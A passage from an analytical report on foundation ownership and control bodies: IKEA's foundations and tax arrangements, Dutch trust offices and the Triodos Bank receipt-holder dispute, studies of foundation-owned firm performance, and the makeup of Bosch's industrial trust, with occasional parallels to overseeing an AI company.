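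The IKEA Foundation also cannot influence how IKEA balances charity against other good uses of money. In November 2026, Neerman reported that IKEA was investing €1.2 billion in price cuts, three times the foundation's grants in 2025. Cheaper furniture helps families short of money, and it may also win back customers. Nobody at the foundation has a vote on this spending, even if they think the same sum would do more good in climate projects.

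In return, the grant-maker depends less on Ingka's results. If Ingka recalled a dangerous chest of drawers and its net profit fell by €100 million, the INGKA Foundation's dividend would fall by €15 million at the present payout rate, and the IMAS Foundation's investments could cover the difference. The IKEA Foundation's staff would have little reason to mind the recall, though they have no part in deciding on it.

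The arrangement only partly frees the owner from financial pressure. The INGKA Foundation has no grant programmes of its own, so it faces no pressure from grantees waiting for money, but it still bears the whole loss when Ingka's value falls. An AI company's foundation that moved its grants elsewhere and kept its shares would be in the same position. Its directors could order a delay without disappointing hospitals or researchers, but they would know that the delay reduced the money available for grants later.

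The INGKA Foundation also makes little visible use of its votes. It calls itself "a passive shareholder" and takes no part in managing or supervising Ingka. A sole shareholder can normally choose a company's supervisors, so the foundation is probably passive by choice. This may suit a retailer whose managers know the business better than a foundation with ten employees does. An overseer that might have to stop the release of a dangerous AI model could not be this passive.

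### The Kamprad family's seats

The Kamprad family may hold up to two of the five seats on the INGKA Foundation's board, according to the foundation's *Governance*. Jonas and Peter Kamprad hold them now. Each director has one vote, so they need at least one other director's support to win a vote. The foundation may not spend money for the family's benefit, apart from moderate pay for serving on its board and committees. The Kamprads therefore have less formal power over Ingka than the Mohns have over Bertelsmann, and no comparable personal stake.

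On the brand side, an advisory council appoints the Interogo Foundation's board. Ingvar Kamprad left the council in 2013 and gave up the right to choose its members, according to doc.surf. By 2020 the rules barred the family from holding a majority of the seats. These rules predate the Inter IKEA Foundation's separation in 2023, so they are only indirect evidence of the family's current influence over the brand. Inter IKEA Group does say that its new owner has no individual beneficiaries.

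The IKEA Foundation has its own governance, and no individual is entitled to its assets or to those of the INGKA and IMAS foundations. The Kamprad family has a separate business, the Ikano Group, which the case study *Foundation Ownership at IKEA* (2023) lists apart from the foundation-owned groups. Ikano runs IKEA stores as a franchisee, so the family can still profit from IKEA and has a financial interest in the terms Inter IKEA offers its franchisees.

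### Criticism of secrecy and low giving

In 2006 *The Economist* estimated that the INGKA Foundation was worth at least $36 billion, which would have made it the richest charity in the world, and criticised it for giving away very little. The foundation's stated purpose at the time was innovation in architecture and interior design. The magazine argued that IKEA's structure kept taxes and disclosure low, rewarded the Kamprads and made a takeover impossible. It could not establish who owned Inter IKEA, because it could trace the ownership only as far as a company in the Netherlands Antilles.

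The complaint about giving was fair but is now partly out of date. The IKEA Foundation has provided almost €3 billion since its founding, more than an eighth of it in 2025. But the 2025 grants are little more than 1% of the magazine's 2006 estimate. American private foundations generally have to distribute about 5% of their investment assets each year, although a stake in an unlisted retailer is much harder to sell than a portfolio of shares and bonds.

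In January 2011, Swedish public television reported that the Interogo Foundation owned Inter IKEA and that Kamprad controlled the foundation. Kamprad confirmed that his family controlled it and said its money was a reserve in case IKEA ran into trouble. He added that keeping taxes down was a natural part of a low-cost company. Interogo still describes the money as a reserve. But a reserve does not have to be secret, and for years the public had no way of knowing who controlled one of the world's best-known brands.

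### The franchise fee and tax

A franchise fee can reduce tax because the store deducts it from its profit. In Germany, where companies pay about 30% tax on profits, a €3 fee cuts a store's tax by €0.90. If the Netherlands taxes the full €3 at its current top rate of 25.8%, it collects €0.77, and IKEA as a whole saves only €0.13. The saving becomes large only if most of the fee leaves the Netherlands without being taxed there.

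The European Commission suspected that this had happened. In December 2017 it opened an inquiry into two Dutch tax rulings for Inter IKEA Systems, the company that collects the fees. Under the 2006 ruling, it paid a large licence fee to a sister company in Luxembourg, which was exempt from tax there. When Luxembourg abolished the exemption, Inter IKEA Systems bought the brand rights with the help of a loan from its parent in Liechtenstein. Inter IKEA Group gives the price as €11.8 billion. The second ruling, from 2011, accepted the price and let Inter IKEA Systems deduct the interest on the loan. At the 25% Dutch tax rate of the time, every €100 million of interest saved it €25 million in tax.

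Inter IKEA replied that the Netherlands had taxed it in line with EU rules. The Commission was investigating whether the Dutch authorities had given the company an advantage that others could not get. If they had, Inter IKEA would have to pay the difference to the Dutch state. Seven years after opening the case, the Commission had not reached a decision. By then EU courts had overturned its rulings against Starbucks, Fiat and Amazon in similar cases, though the Commission had won against Apple.

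Both groups now report substantial tax rates and publish their taxes country by country. Ingka's rate was 32.8% in the year to August 2025, according to Ingka Group. Inter IKEA's was 21.3% that year and 21.4% the next, according to Inter IKEA Group's *Effective tax rate*. These rates make it hard to argue that IKEA as a whole pays almost no tax today. They do not show whether the profit is in the right countries, because each group calculates its rate on what remains after franchise fees and interest.

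## The case that a split mainly protects insiders: Dutch trust offices

IKEA's foundations own their companies outright, so no outside investor loses money when the foundations make a mistake. Many companies in the Netherlands, by contrast, have given the votes to a trust office and sold the economic rights to the public as depositary receipts. Critics of separating votes from dividends draw their best evidence from these companies, because the losses fall on savers and pension funds that bought the receipts.

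### How a trust office works

Suppose a company wants to raise €50 million. In the procedure that the Dutch law firm Houthoff describes, it issues a million shares to a foundation, and the foundation issues one receipt for each share. Investors pay €50 per receipt, and the foundation passes the money to the company. If the company later pays a dividend of €2 a share, the foundation receives €2 million and passes it to the investors. The foundation casts the votes for all million shares at the shareholders' meeting.

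The foundation legally owns the whole company but has no economic interest in it. In the earlier model of the overseer's decision, the foundation's *s* is zero, even lower than that of Bosch's industrial trust.

*Repurposing Institutions*, by De Jong, Jonker and colleagues, traces Dutch trust offices to the late seventeenth century, when they repackaged securities for administrative convenience. They later made foreign securities easier to trade. From the 1930s, their main purpose became shielding the directors of large companies from shareholders and hostile takeovers. The basic form hardly changed as its purpose shifted, so the form reveals little about who benefits from a trust office.

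### How the structure entrenches managers

A company might be worth €100 a share under good managers but trade at €60 because its present ones are poor. Normally, a bidder can offer €75, buy a majority, replace the managers and gain up to €25 a share. The investors who sell get €15 more than the market price, and managers elsewhere have a reason to run their companies well. If a trust office holds the votes, a bidder could buy every depositary receipt and still be unable to replace the managers. They stay, and the investors' holdings remain worth €40 a share less than they would be under good managers.

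A split can protect insiders even when everyone acts in good faith. Managers often have a say in who joins the foundation's board, and they tend to favour people who think well of them. The board relies on the managers for much of its information. Its members also lose no money if the company does badly, so they have little reason to confront the managers. This lack of financial risk is the usual economic objection to controllers without a stake. A founding family can benefit in the same way if it keeps seats on the voting body, as the Mohns do at Bertelsmann.

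A declared purpose, even a sincere one, may make poor managers even harder to remove. Investors can compare a company's return with its competitors', but continuity, independence and a social mission are harder to measure. People also tend to see the current managers as defenders of the mission, so any attempt to remove them looks like an attack on it.

### Who votes in a takeover fight

Article 2:118a of the Dutch Civil Code lets holders of listed receipts ask the trust office for a proxy and then vote the underlying shares as they choose. If the holders of 300,000 out of a million receipts do so, they cast 300,000 votes and the office casts the other 700,000.

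The office may limit, refuse or withdraw these proxies if someone launches or threatens a hostile bid. It may also do so if an investor or group has at least 25% of the capital, or if the office thinks a holder's vote would seriously conflict with the company's interests. The office can use this power only if independent people have most of the votes on its board. Current and former directors of the company, its employees and its regular advisers do not count as independent.

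A bidder who has bought 600,000 of the million receipts can therefore have no votes at the decisive meeting, while the office casts all one million. Investors can vote on routine matters but may lose their votes when control of the company is at stake. The government once proposed abolishing this exception in a memorandum to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, but the exception stayed in place.

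*The Dutch Corporate Governance Code* (2025) is stricter than the law. Under the code, a company may use receipts to stop a chance majority from taking decisions at a poorly attended meeting. It should not use them as a defence against takeovers, and the trust office should grant proxies in all circumstances. But a company may depart from the code if it explains why. Chambers' *Shareholders' Rights and Shareholder Activism 2025* (2025), a legal guide, still lists receipts among the defences against activist investors, because they leave the votes with "a friendly protective foundation".

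### Why ING and Unilever gave up their trust offices

The bank ING had a trust office from 1991. In 2015 ING reviewed the structure with a law firm and an adviser on shareholder voting, and asked investors for their views. It then proposed to abolish the office as part of wider changes to its corporate governance. Shareholders approved this on 25 April 2016, and on 26 July the receipts became ordinary shares, according to ING.

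The consumer goods company Unilever ended its trust office structure three years later. Stichting Administratiekantoor Unilever N.V.'s *Agenda with explanatory notes for the meeting of holders of depositary receipts* (2018) had already included a vote on the matter, but the depositary receipts remained for another eight months. In May 2019 the company asked the trust office to consider ending them. The holders approved, and the structure ended on 28 June. Unilever (2019) gave good corporate governance as the reason.

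Both companies evidently thought that their investors would prefer shares with votes, which fits the critics' view. But their managers proposed the change themselves, which they are unlikely to have done if they had relied on the trust office to keep their jobs. The trust office may not have protected them much by then, because investors who wanted to vote could already do so in normal times, and a bidder for a Dutch bank needs the regulator's approval anyway.

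### Triodos Bank and the savers who could not sell

Triodos Bank, founded in 1980, specialises in sustainable banking. Its trust office, SAAT, owns all the shares, and savers who sympathised with the bank's mission bought the receipts. When voting, SAAT must consider the interests of the receipt holders and the bank, and the principles in the bank's stated purpose.

Until 2023 the receipts were not listed, and the holders had no vote at the bank's shareholders' meeting. They elected SAAT's board but had little choice. According to SAAT's *Leeswijzer bij de wijziging van de administratievoorwaarden en statuten* (2024), a guide to proposed changes in its rules, SAAT's board made a binding nomination, which the bank's executive board had to approve first. The bank's managers could therefore veto candidates for the body that voted all the bank's shares.

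If the holders rejected a nomination, SAAT's board made another. The holders could make a nomination non-binding only with two thirds of the votes cast, and those votes had to represent more than half of all receipts by face value. At a meeting in March 2025, the 1,309 holders who took part in person, online or by proxy had 685,561 votes, while the bank had about 14.5 million receipts. A cap of 1,000 votes per holder lowered the vote total, but these holders clearly had far less than half of all receipts.

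Savers bought and sold Triodos receipts through the bank's trading system, at a price calculated each week from the bank's net assets. On a stock exchange, a rush of sellers pushes the price down until buyers appear. Triodos's price did not change with supply and demand, so sellers had to wait until enough people were willing to pay €84 or the system could absorb the surplus.

Triodos closed the system on 18 March 2020, at the start of the pandemic. According to the timeline in Triodos Bank's *Settlement offer* (2025), the system reopened on 13 October, and two weeks later the bank limited sales to €1,000 a week per account. At that rate, a saver with €20,000 in receipts would have needed 20 weeks to sell them all, but Triodos stopped trading again after 10 weeks, on 5 January 2021, and did not reopen the system.

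The investors' association VEB estimated that savers could hardly touch about €1.2 billion. Labour member of parliament Nijboer (2023) wrote in a set of questions, *Vragen van het lid Nijboer (PvdA) aan de Minister van Financiën*, that more than 43,000 people could not access their money. Trading resumed in July 2023 on a platform with weekly auctions, and the price fell sharply.

| Date | Price or value per receipt | Basis |
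|---|---|---|
| March 2020 | €84 | the bank's net assets |
| End of 2022 | €89 | the bank's net assets |
| January 2023 | €60 | the bank's estimate of economic value |
| July 2023 | €50 | first auction |
| End of 2023 | €20.50 | auction |
| June 2025 | €30 | reference price for the stock exchange listing |

A saver with 100 receipts had €8,400 on paper in March 2020 and could have sold them for about €2,050 at the end of 2023. The trust office doesn't deserve all the blame for this. The €84 per receipt was an accounting value, and investors often pay less than that for a bank's shares. Buyers would not have paid €84 even if savers had held the votes. But savers with votes could have pressed the bank to act sooner. Triodos took almost a year after the second closure to choose a new kind of trading platform and another 18 months to open it.

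### The holders go to court

In October 2022 SCTB, a foundation representing receipt holders, asked the Enterprise Chamber, an Amsterdam court for company disputes, to order an inquiry. According to Triodos Bank, SCTB wanted experts to find out why the old trading system had failed, and to do so before the bank settled on a new one. The bank replied that an inquiry would strain the organisation and delay the listing on the new platform.

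The court ruled on 16 March 2023. According to VEB's *Jaarverslag 2023*, the court found good reasons to doubt that the bank's policy had been sound but refused an inquiry because it considered a successful listing more important for the bank. Triodos announced that the court had ruled in line with the bank's reasoning, but did not mention the doubts. After the ruling, the holders could neither vote the managers out nor get an official account of what had gone wrong.

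In January 2025 Triodos Bank offered €10 per receipt to people who had owned receipts on 28 June 2023 and agreed to drop their claims. It excluded anyone whose claim had already reached a final outcome, for example in court (Triodos Bank, 2025). SCTB, which had helped to negotiate the offer, supported it. Later that year the bank reported that holders had registered 11.7 million receipts, or 82.4%.

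This compensation is worth less than it seems, because the receipt holders have the economic rights to the bank and so bear the cost of paying it. Paying €10 on each of 11.7 million receipts cost the bank €117 million, or about €8 for every receipt in existence, before any tax relief. A holder who accepted the offer and kept the receipts therefore received €10 per receipt but bore a cost of about €8.

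### What SAAT did with its votes

SAAT cast all the votes at the bank's shareholders' meetings while the savers' money was locked in. In March 2022 the shareholders' meeting approved a limited programme to buy back receipts, which the bank withdrew four months later. In October the shareholders' meeting adopted all the bank's proposals. The bank's timeline lists no SAAT vote against the managers in these years, although the bank would have had little reason to publicise one.

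At the March 2025 meeting, Hugo Hurts, a board member of SCTB, blamed SAAT's three-part duty and complained that the holders' interests had always lost out slightly to the other two (SAAT's minutes, *Concept Notulen van de Vergadering van Certificaathouders*, 2025). Broad mandates do have this weakness, because a controller that may weigh three interests as it sees fit can defend almost any vote by pointing to one of them.

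SAAT did give up much of its power. One week after the court's ruling, it let the holders choose a new voting policy, and they chose one share, one vote. Since the listing on the auction platform, holders have been able to vote at the bank's meetings.

SAAT also pressed the bank about the platform, which was not working well. In April 2024 it told holders that it expected a convincing plan, with a timetable, by the bank's annual meeting on 17 May. Three days before the meeting, Triodos announced that it would prepare for a listing on the Euronext Amsterdam stock exchange. SAAT (2024) says the bank had reviewed the platform partly because SAAT insisted. A trust office can evidently push managers to act, but this came four years after the first suspension, and by then the holders already had votes of their own.

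The receipts began trading on the exchange on 18 June 2025. According to Triodos Bank, its finance chief said a year later that trading volumes had risen significantly and institutional investors were taking more interest. SAAT still holds the shares, and its main task is now to protect the bank's independence, above all against a hostile takeover.

### The reply: protection is the purpose

Defenders of trust offices can accept most of this history and still deny that the split mainly protects insiders. Suppose a large commercial bank wants to turn Triodos into an ordinary lender and offers €60 for receipts that trade at €30. Many holders would sell, but a trust office that protects the mission has to stop them, and they miss out on €30 per receipt as a result. Investors' losses therefore don't by themselves show that the office has failed. Buyers can also find out in advance that the receipts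 carry limited votes. The government told the Tweede Kamer in 2023 that the structure was common and entirely legal.

The risk that the code identifies in poorly attended meetings is also realistic. Only about 3% of Triodos's holders took part in the March 2025 meeting, even though they had had good reason to be angry for years. A determined group with a few per cent of the receipts could have dominated the meeting.

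But a control body can be protected from investors without being protected from everybody. It matters whether anyone can remove it if it fails, for instance by neglecting the mission or ignoring managers' mistakes. SAAT's plans for its own board would make removal harder. In February 2024 it proposed that the board choose its own members, with the holders able only to recommend candidates. The holders rejected this, and in March 2025 SAAT asked them again. Whoever appoints a SAAT director can also dismiss that director, so under the proposal only the board could dismiss its members.

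SAAT's chair, Alexander Rinnooy Kan, argued that the board had to appoint its own members because it must be independent of both the bank and the holders, and a hostile bidder could become the largest holder. SCTB had opposed the plan in 2024, when it saw no balanced overall package, but now supported it because a Euronext listing was in prospect and the rules were being simplified. Another holder, Jean-Marc van Nypelseer, feared that a bidder would only need to win over a couple of directors, and claimed to have seen boards of small Belgian banks take money to sell. Rinnooy Kan could not promise that this would never happen.

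Parts of the proposal would clearly reduce entrenchment. The bank's managers would lose their veto over candidates. Directors could not own receipts or have worked for the bank, and would have to leave after eight years. SAAT also notes that the corporate governance code recommends self-appointment, but it cites the code selectively. SAAT is prepared to refuse proxies in a takeover fight, which the code advises against.

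Rinnooy Kan's argument rules out letting the bank or the holders elect the directors, but an outside body whose votes are not for sale could still appoint them, as the Royal Danish Academy of Sciences does at the Carlsberg Foundation. The Dutch central bank already examines whether SAAT's directors are reliable and of good repute, and a court can dismiss a foundation's director for serious failings. Neither is likely to remove an honest board that trusts the managers too much.

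Bosch's industrial trust also does badly on this test, since its partners choose their own successors and no authority supervises them. This has not led to a scandal like the one at Triodos, so a control body that outsiders cannot remove may still behave well. Anthropic accepted the opposite risk by letting a large enough majority of its stockholders change its trust. They could use that power against trustees who neglect their duty, but also against trustees who carry it out faithfully.

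## What studies of foundation-owned companies show

Triodos's trust office and Bosch's industrial trust both vote shares without a real financial stake, but only Triodos's savers ended up in court. Single cases like these cannot settle whether those who control a company do it better when they have a financial stake in it. Since the 1990s, economists have compared larger numbers of foundation-owned companies with other companies and with one another. Thomsen and Kavadis call this literature "limited, but growing".

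Almost all of the research on foundation-owned companies concerns foundations that have both voting rights and dividend rights. It still tests part of the argument that controllers should have an economic stake, because a foundation's directors cannot keep its dividends for themselves. If controllers need their own money at risk, foundation-owned companies should do worse than companies with ordinary owners.

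### Comparisons with ordinary owners

Most studies find no gap in performance between foundation-owned companies and others. In a review of the international evidence, Thomsen concludes that the two perform roughly on a par. The usual measure is return on assets, which is profit before interest and tax as a percentage of the value of everything the company owns. A company with assets of €200 million and a profit of €10 million has a return of 5%.

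The average combines different results for large and small companies. Thomsen cites Christa Børsting and colleagues, who followed all Danish foundation-owned companies from 2000 to 2012. The large ones earned more on their assets than other large companies, while the small ones earned less than other small companies. Foundation-owned companies grew by 4.8% a year, compared with 6.7% for other companies.

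The German results are less favourable. Draheim and Franke (2017), in *Foundation owned firms*, studied 164 companies and matched each with up to five others of similar size in the same industry, 757 in all. Most of the matches were family firms or had only a few owners. A company counted as foundation-owned if a foundation held at least 2% of the votes or capital, but in 112 of the 164 companies a foundation held a majority of the votes.

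Between 2003 and 2012, the median foundation-owned company earned 6.7% on its assets, while the median matched company earned 7.5%. But the foundation-owned companies' returns varied less from year to year, with a standard deviation of 3.7 percentage points compared with 4.8. To account for this, Draheim and Franke calculated each company's Sharpe ratio, which is its average return above the money market rate divided by the standard deviation. The median ratio was 1.06 for foundation-owned companies and 1.09 for matched companies, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

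They also ran a regression that controls for risk and found a larger gap, of roughly two to four percentage points. This probably overstates the gap. The method estimates how a company's return rises as its own sales grow, adjusts each company's return for its sales, and compares what is left. Foundation-owned companies are larger, so the adjustment deducts more from their returns. At median sales of €151 million for foundation-owned companies and €109 million for the others, this alone could account for about 1.7 points of the gap.

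Draheim and Franke looked for signs that insiders were benefiting from the lack of ordinary owners. Foundation-owned companies spent about 31% more on staff relative to sales than matched companies did, but their wages were no higher and they did not pay their top managers more per head. Their hiring and firing was also similar. The results give little support to the view that managers enrich themselves when nobody in control has a personal stake, though managers can benefit from a secure position in ways other than higher pay.

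After controlling for risk, Draheim and Franke found no significant difference in return on assets between companies owned by charitable foundations and those owned by family foundations. This comparison tests the value of a personal stake more directly, because a family foundation supports the founder's relatives, who have a reason to press for profit.

In the newest and most favourable study, *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance*, Schröder and Thomsen (2025) compared listed companies from more than 40 countries between 2001 and 2020. They counted a company as foundation-owned if its largest owner was a foundation with at least 20% of the votes. These companies had an average return on assets of 12.1%, compared with 10.0% for family-owned and investor-owned companies of similar size in the same industries. The figures are before depreciation, so they are not comparable with the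 German ones.

Investors also valued the foundation-owned companies more highly. Schröder and Thomsen measured this with Tobin's q, which is the market value of a company's shares plus its debt, divided by the book value of its assets. The ratio averaged 1.63 for foundation-owned companies and 1.32 for the others, and the gap grew after the 2008 financial crisis. Companies owned by charitable foundations had higher profit margins than those owned by family foundations, the opposite of what one would expect from the argument for a personal stake.

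Thomsen wrote or co-wrote much of this research, and enterprise foundations, including the Carlsberg and Interogo foundations, helped fund the 2025 study. The less favorable German study is therefore a useful check, though these ties don't make the 2025 results wrong.

### Managerial distance

If foundation directors have no money at stake, something else must make some of them good controllers. *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2013) compares foundations with one another to find out what that is. The sample covers 113 non-financial Danish companies from 2003 to 2008, each with a foundation holding more than half of the votes.

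Some of these foundations have the same board members as their company and no staff or office of their own. Others have separate directors and premises and control several companies. Hansmann and Thomsen call this separation between foundation and company "managerial distance". They score it from 0 to 6, with one point for each "yes" on six yes-or-no features.

| Feature that adds a point | Return on assets with it | Return on assets without it |
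|---|---|---|
| No more than two people sit on both boards | 6.6% | 3.8% |
| Other owners hold part of the capital | 7.0% | 3.8% |
| The company's shares trade on a stock exchange | 10.6% | 4.3% |
| The foundation owns more than one company | 7.4% | 4.3% |
| The foundation has a different address | 7.3% | 4.4% |
| The charter states a general charitable purpose | 5.4% | 4.4% |

The average score was 2.2 and the average return on assets was 5.1%. After controlling for size, debt, industry and year, Hansmann and Thomsen found that each extra point on the score was associated with a return about one percentage point higher, or €10 million a year for a company with assets of €1 billion. Return on equity showed a similar pattern, but sales growth did not. The six features often occur together, so their effects are hard to isolate, but the separation of the boards mattered most. On its own, it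 was associated with a return about two percentage points higher.

Hansmann and Thomsen explain this with the idea of virtual ownership. Directors of the larger Danish foundations received about $13,600 a year on average, and the typical director was 64, so neither pay nor career prospects offer much motivation. But directors who stand at some distance from the company, whom they call "virtual owners", see it roughly as an outside investor would, as a business with results to judge.

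They suggest three reasons why distance could have this effect. Managers have fewer chances to lobby directors they seldom meet. Directors come to identify with the foundation instead of the company. They are also less likely to defend their own past decisions. Somebody who approved a new factory as a company director is badly placed to judge, as a foundation director, whether it was a mistake. The data do not show which reason matters most.

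Chief executive turnover fits the theory. Each extra point of distance nearly doubled the odds that a company would change its chief executive in a given year. Poor results also made a change more likely at companies with distant foundations, but made no significant difference where the distance score was zero. Hansmann and Thomsen could not tell dismissals from retirements, so this evidence is only suggestive.

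Until 2011, Danish law required more than half of a banking foundation's board to also sit on the bank's board. Several of these banks failed in the financial crisis after taking excessive risks. Parliament abolished the rule after these failures and after seeing early results from Hansmann and Thomsen's research.

Some overlap between the two boards can be better than complete separation. Companies had the highest return on assets, 9.4%, when their own directors filled some seats on the foundation's board but no more than a quarter. Where the boards had no members in common, the return was only 3.5%. One or two shared members may be enough to keep the foundation informed. At Bosch, six of the industrial trust's ten partners sit on the company's supervisory board, a far larger share than in the best-performing group.

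The benefit of distance may also depend on having outside shareholders. When Hansmann and Thomsen looked only at the 67 companies that a foundation owned completely, the link between distance and profit disappeared. Outside shareholders can complain about poor results, and a listed company's share price shows every day how investors value it. Without either, a distant board may have little information except what the managers tell it.

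Foundation boards that are independent of company managers may still be influenced by others, such as politicians. In Italy, local politicians dominate the boards of many foundations that own banks. According to Thomsen's review, these banks have had more bad loans and less core capital than others. The review also reports that Danish foundations whose boards choose their own successors did no worse financially than foundations with outside appointments, and perhaps slightly better. This offers some reassurance about self-appointment, but only about profit. A self-appointing board could earn good returns while neglecting the rest of its mandate.

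The evidence for virtual ownership is an imperfect guide for an AI company's overseer, because the distant directors in Denmark seem to have been better at pursuing profit, and the overseer may have to give some up. But the reasons for keeping a distance should still apply. A trustee who had approved a model's release as a company director would find it hard to judge later whether the release was safe.

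### The size of the stake

Hansmann and Thomsen also grouped the companies by the foundation's share of the capital. If foundations with larger stakes were better controllers, returns should rise steadily from the top of this table to the bottom.

| Foundation's share of the capital | Share of observations | Return on assets |
|---|---|---|
| up to 25% | 4% | 4.5% |
| over 25% to 50% | 14% | 6.5% |
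| over 50% to 75% | 12% | 10.0% |
| over 75% but less than 100% | 12% | 4.8% |
| 100% | 58% | 3.9% |

Returns rise with the foundation's ownership share until it reaches about three quarters of the company, then drop sharply. The rise fits the argument for giving the foundation an economic stake, but the drop does not, since a foundation that owns the whole company bears all the losses from bad management. Part of the pattern may have nothing to do with control, because profitable companies can sell shares to outsiders more easily.

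The foundations in the top row come closest to a split, with a majority of the votes and at most a quarter of the capital. The low return in that row is weak evidence against a split, because it rests on about 22 annual observations, perhaps from only five companies. No foundation in the sample had votes without any capital. The distance score can't show the effect of such a complete split either, because it gives a foundation the same point for outside ownership whether it has 99% of the capital or 0.01%.

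Draheim and Franke found a similar curve for votes in Germany. They estimate that return on assets peaks when a foundation has about 60% of the votes, and conclude that foundations do better alongside other owners. A stock exchange listing also seemed to help foundation-owned companies in Denmark and Germany. But in the worldwide study, Schröder and Thomsen found that return on assets was 3.4 percentage points lower in listed foundation-owned companies than in unlisted ones. They suspect that outside shareholders push for quick profits. The evidence is therefore mixed on whether market pressure makes a foundation a better owner.

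A stake might also motivate a foundation that wants money to give away. Hansmann and Thomsen expected foundations with a general charitable purpose to seek higher profits, because their directors would have more uses for the money. But of the six features, this one had the weakest link with returns, and the difference could be due to chance. Nearly every foundation in these studies receives dividends, so the comparison doesn't show what would happen without any. It does suggest that wanting to make grants adds little to a controller's discipline.

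### Fourteen German foundations without a claim on profit

A German partnership needs at least one partner with unlimited liability for its debts. In 14 of the companies in Draheim and Franke's sample, a family foundation takes this role so that no person has to. The foundation controls the company through its right to manage it and receives a fixed fee, but in most cases it has no share of the profits.

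The results for these companies conflict. Their median return on assets was a third higher than that of their matches, though the difference was not statistically significant. In the regression, they did much worse than other foundation-owned companies, but this difference was no longer significant when Draheim and Franke matched companies by age as well as size. The form may also attract weaker companies, since unlimited liability is most dangerous when profits are low.

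These foundations showed no sign of being lax about costs. When sales fell by 10%, their companies cut spending on staff by about 5.7%, compared with 2.8% at other foundation-owned companies. Draheim and Franke think thin financial reserves may explain the difference, so the larger cuts don't necessarily reflect stricter control.

These foundations are a poor proxy for Bosch's industrial trust because they mainly protect people from liability and no charity receives the profits. Draheim and Franke recorded each foundation's votes and capital separately, but they did not test whether a difference between the two affects performance. No study seems to look separately at companies in which a charity holds the capital and another body holds the votes.

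Such a study would include too few companies to find much. In the Danish sample, returns had a standard deviation of 8.1 percentage points. The average return of five split companies in a single year would therefore have a margin of error of about seven points either way, which is more than the average company's return. Extra years would help only a little, because they would cover the same few companies. Bosch and Mahle both make car parts, so a bad decade for that industry would look like a failure of the split.

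### Cause and effect

Even the larger samples mostly show correlations. Profit might create distance between a foundation and its company, for example if a successful company lists its shares and its foundation then hires staff and moves into its own office. Hansmann and Thomsen tested this with 1998 data for about 85 of the companies in their sample. Distance in 1998 predicted returns in 2003–2008, but returns in 1998 did not predict later distance, which makes it less likely that profit came first.

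A common cause could still explain the finding. A capable founder might build a good company and also give its foundation an independent board, and both could last for decades. Hansmann and Thomsen reply that board structures arose largely by historical accident, which they infer partly from conversations with foundation directors. But the distance between foundation and company hardly changed in most cases during the study, so they could seldom compare the same company before and after a change.

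Comparisons with ordinary owners have a similar weakness, because founders are more likely to leave a strong company to a foundation than a failing one. Schröder and Thomsen accept this but point out that the foundations in their sample had kept their stakes for an average of 44 years. Few founders could have predicted profits that far ahead. Still, a strong brand or a good position in a growing industry can last a long time, and companies that failed during those years are missing from the sample.

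Changes of ownership offer a better test. Thomsen's review describes a study he wrote with Johan Kuhn, in which companies that moved to foundation ownership then performed statistically no differently from similar companies that did not. The review also describes a study by Ann-Kristin Achleitner and colleagues of 52 announcements about foundations' stakes in listed German companies. Share prices rose when foundations reduced their stakes but did not fall significantly when foundations increased them. Investors may have welcomed the reductions because they made a takeover more likely, in which case the price rises would be weak evidence of how well the foundations had run the companies.

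### Decisions that cost money

All these studies measure controllers' performance mainly by profit, growth or market value. A controller that did its duty as an overseer could look bad on each of them. Suppose a company with assets of €10 billion earns €500 million, a return of 5%. Its controller then orders it to withdraw an unsafe product at a cost of €200 million. The return drops to 3%, which would count as worse performance in a regression even if the decision saved lives.

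Survival is a slightly better measure for a founder who wants the company to last, though a company that lasts can still harm people outside it. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen et al., 2018) uses Danish data to show that foundations keep their companies for a long time and govern them for the long term. According to Thomsen's review, foundation-owned companies also borrow less, replace their managers less often and survive longer.

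The closest evidence on public benefit comes from ratings of companies' environmental and social performance. Schröder and Thomsen studied listed companies from 2003 to 2020 and found that foundation-owned companies scored higher than comparable ones, according to a summary in Copenhagen Business School's *Research*. Their worldwide study also found that foundation-owned companies cut fewer jobs during the financial crisis, though the statistical evidence for this is weak.

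Companies can improve ratings of this kind in many inexpensive ways, such as publishing a climate policy. Copenhagen Business School also stresses that the foundation-owned companies achieved their scores "without sacrificing financial returns". That is good news for founders considering a foundation, but the study therefore offers little evidence about what a controller does when the public interest requires a real financial sacrifice.

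## Who sits on the control body

Bosch's industrial trust has almost no money at stake in Bosch, but in spring 2026 eight of its ten partners either managed the company or sat on its supervisory board. These partners might favour the managers because of their own careers, friendships or past decisions, even though the trust's tiny dividend gives them no reason to.

### The ten partners at Bosch

The table combines the list of partners and supervisors published by Bosch with the change of April 2026, when Alexander Birken replaced Gerd Chrzanowski.

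| Partner | Post at Bosch, April to June 2026 | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Stefan Asenkerschbaumer | chair of the supervisory board | former deputy chief executive of Bosch |
| Eberhard Veit | supervisory board | the trust's other general partner |
| Christof Bosch | supervisory board | spokesman for the founder's family |
| Elgar Fleisch | supervisory board | professor of technology management |
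| Michael Kaschke | supervisory board | president of an association that funds science |
| Peter Spuhler | supervisory board | majority owner of the train maker Stadler Rail |
| Stefan Hartung | chief executive | Bosch manager |
| Christian Fischer | deputy chief executive | Bosch manager |
| Lino Guzzella | none | former president of the university ETH Zurich |
| Alexander Birken | none | chair of the retailer Otto's supervisory board |

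Only Asenkerschbaumer, Hartung and Fischer came from Bosch's own management. The other five with posts at Bosch were supervisors, and their double role is less worrying because choosing supervisors is the trust's main job. A supervisor who owns a train maker and has never managed anything at Bosch can criticise its managers fairly freely. But the three from management were the head of the trust and the two most senior executives it oversees.

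Fischer became chief executive on 1 July 2026, according to Bosch. The caption to a Bosch press photo, *Dr. Stefan Hartung*, shows that Hartung, his immediate predecessor, left the trust when he gave up the job. The chief executive still has a seat in the trust. Seven of the nine other partners in the table have a post at Bosch.

### From the management board to the head of the trust

Asenkerschbaumer has led both the trust and the supervisory board since 1 January 2022, according to Bosch's *Professor Stefan Asenkerschbaumer*. He came directly from the management board. His predecessor in both posts, Franz Fehrenbach, was Bosch's chief executive until 2012. Former top managers have therefore led the trust for more than 14 years.

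At listed German companies, a former executive normally has to wait two years before joining the supervisory board. The rule doesn't apply to Bosch, which isn't listed. Even if it did, it would hardly restrain the trust, because a candidate can skip the wait if shareholders with more than a quarter of the votes propose them, and the trust has 93%.

People also join the trust from the supervisory board. According to Bosch, the pollster Renate Köcher joined the board in 2012 and became a partner in the trust in 2016. By then she had spent four years reviewing the managers' plans, so she knew the business well but had also approved much of what it was doing.

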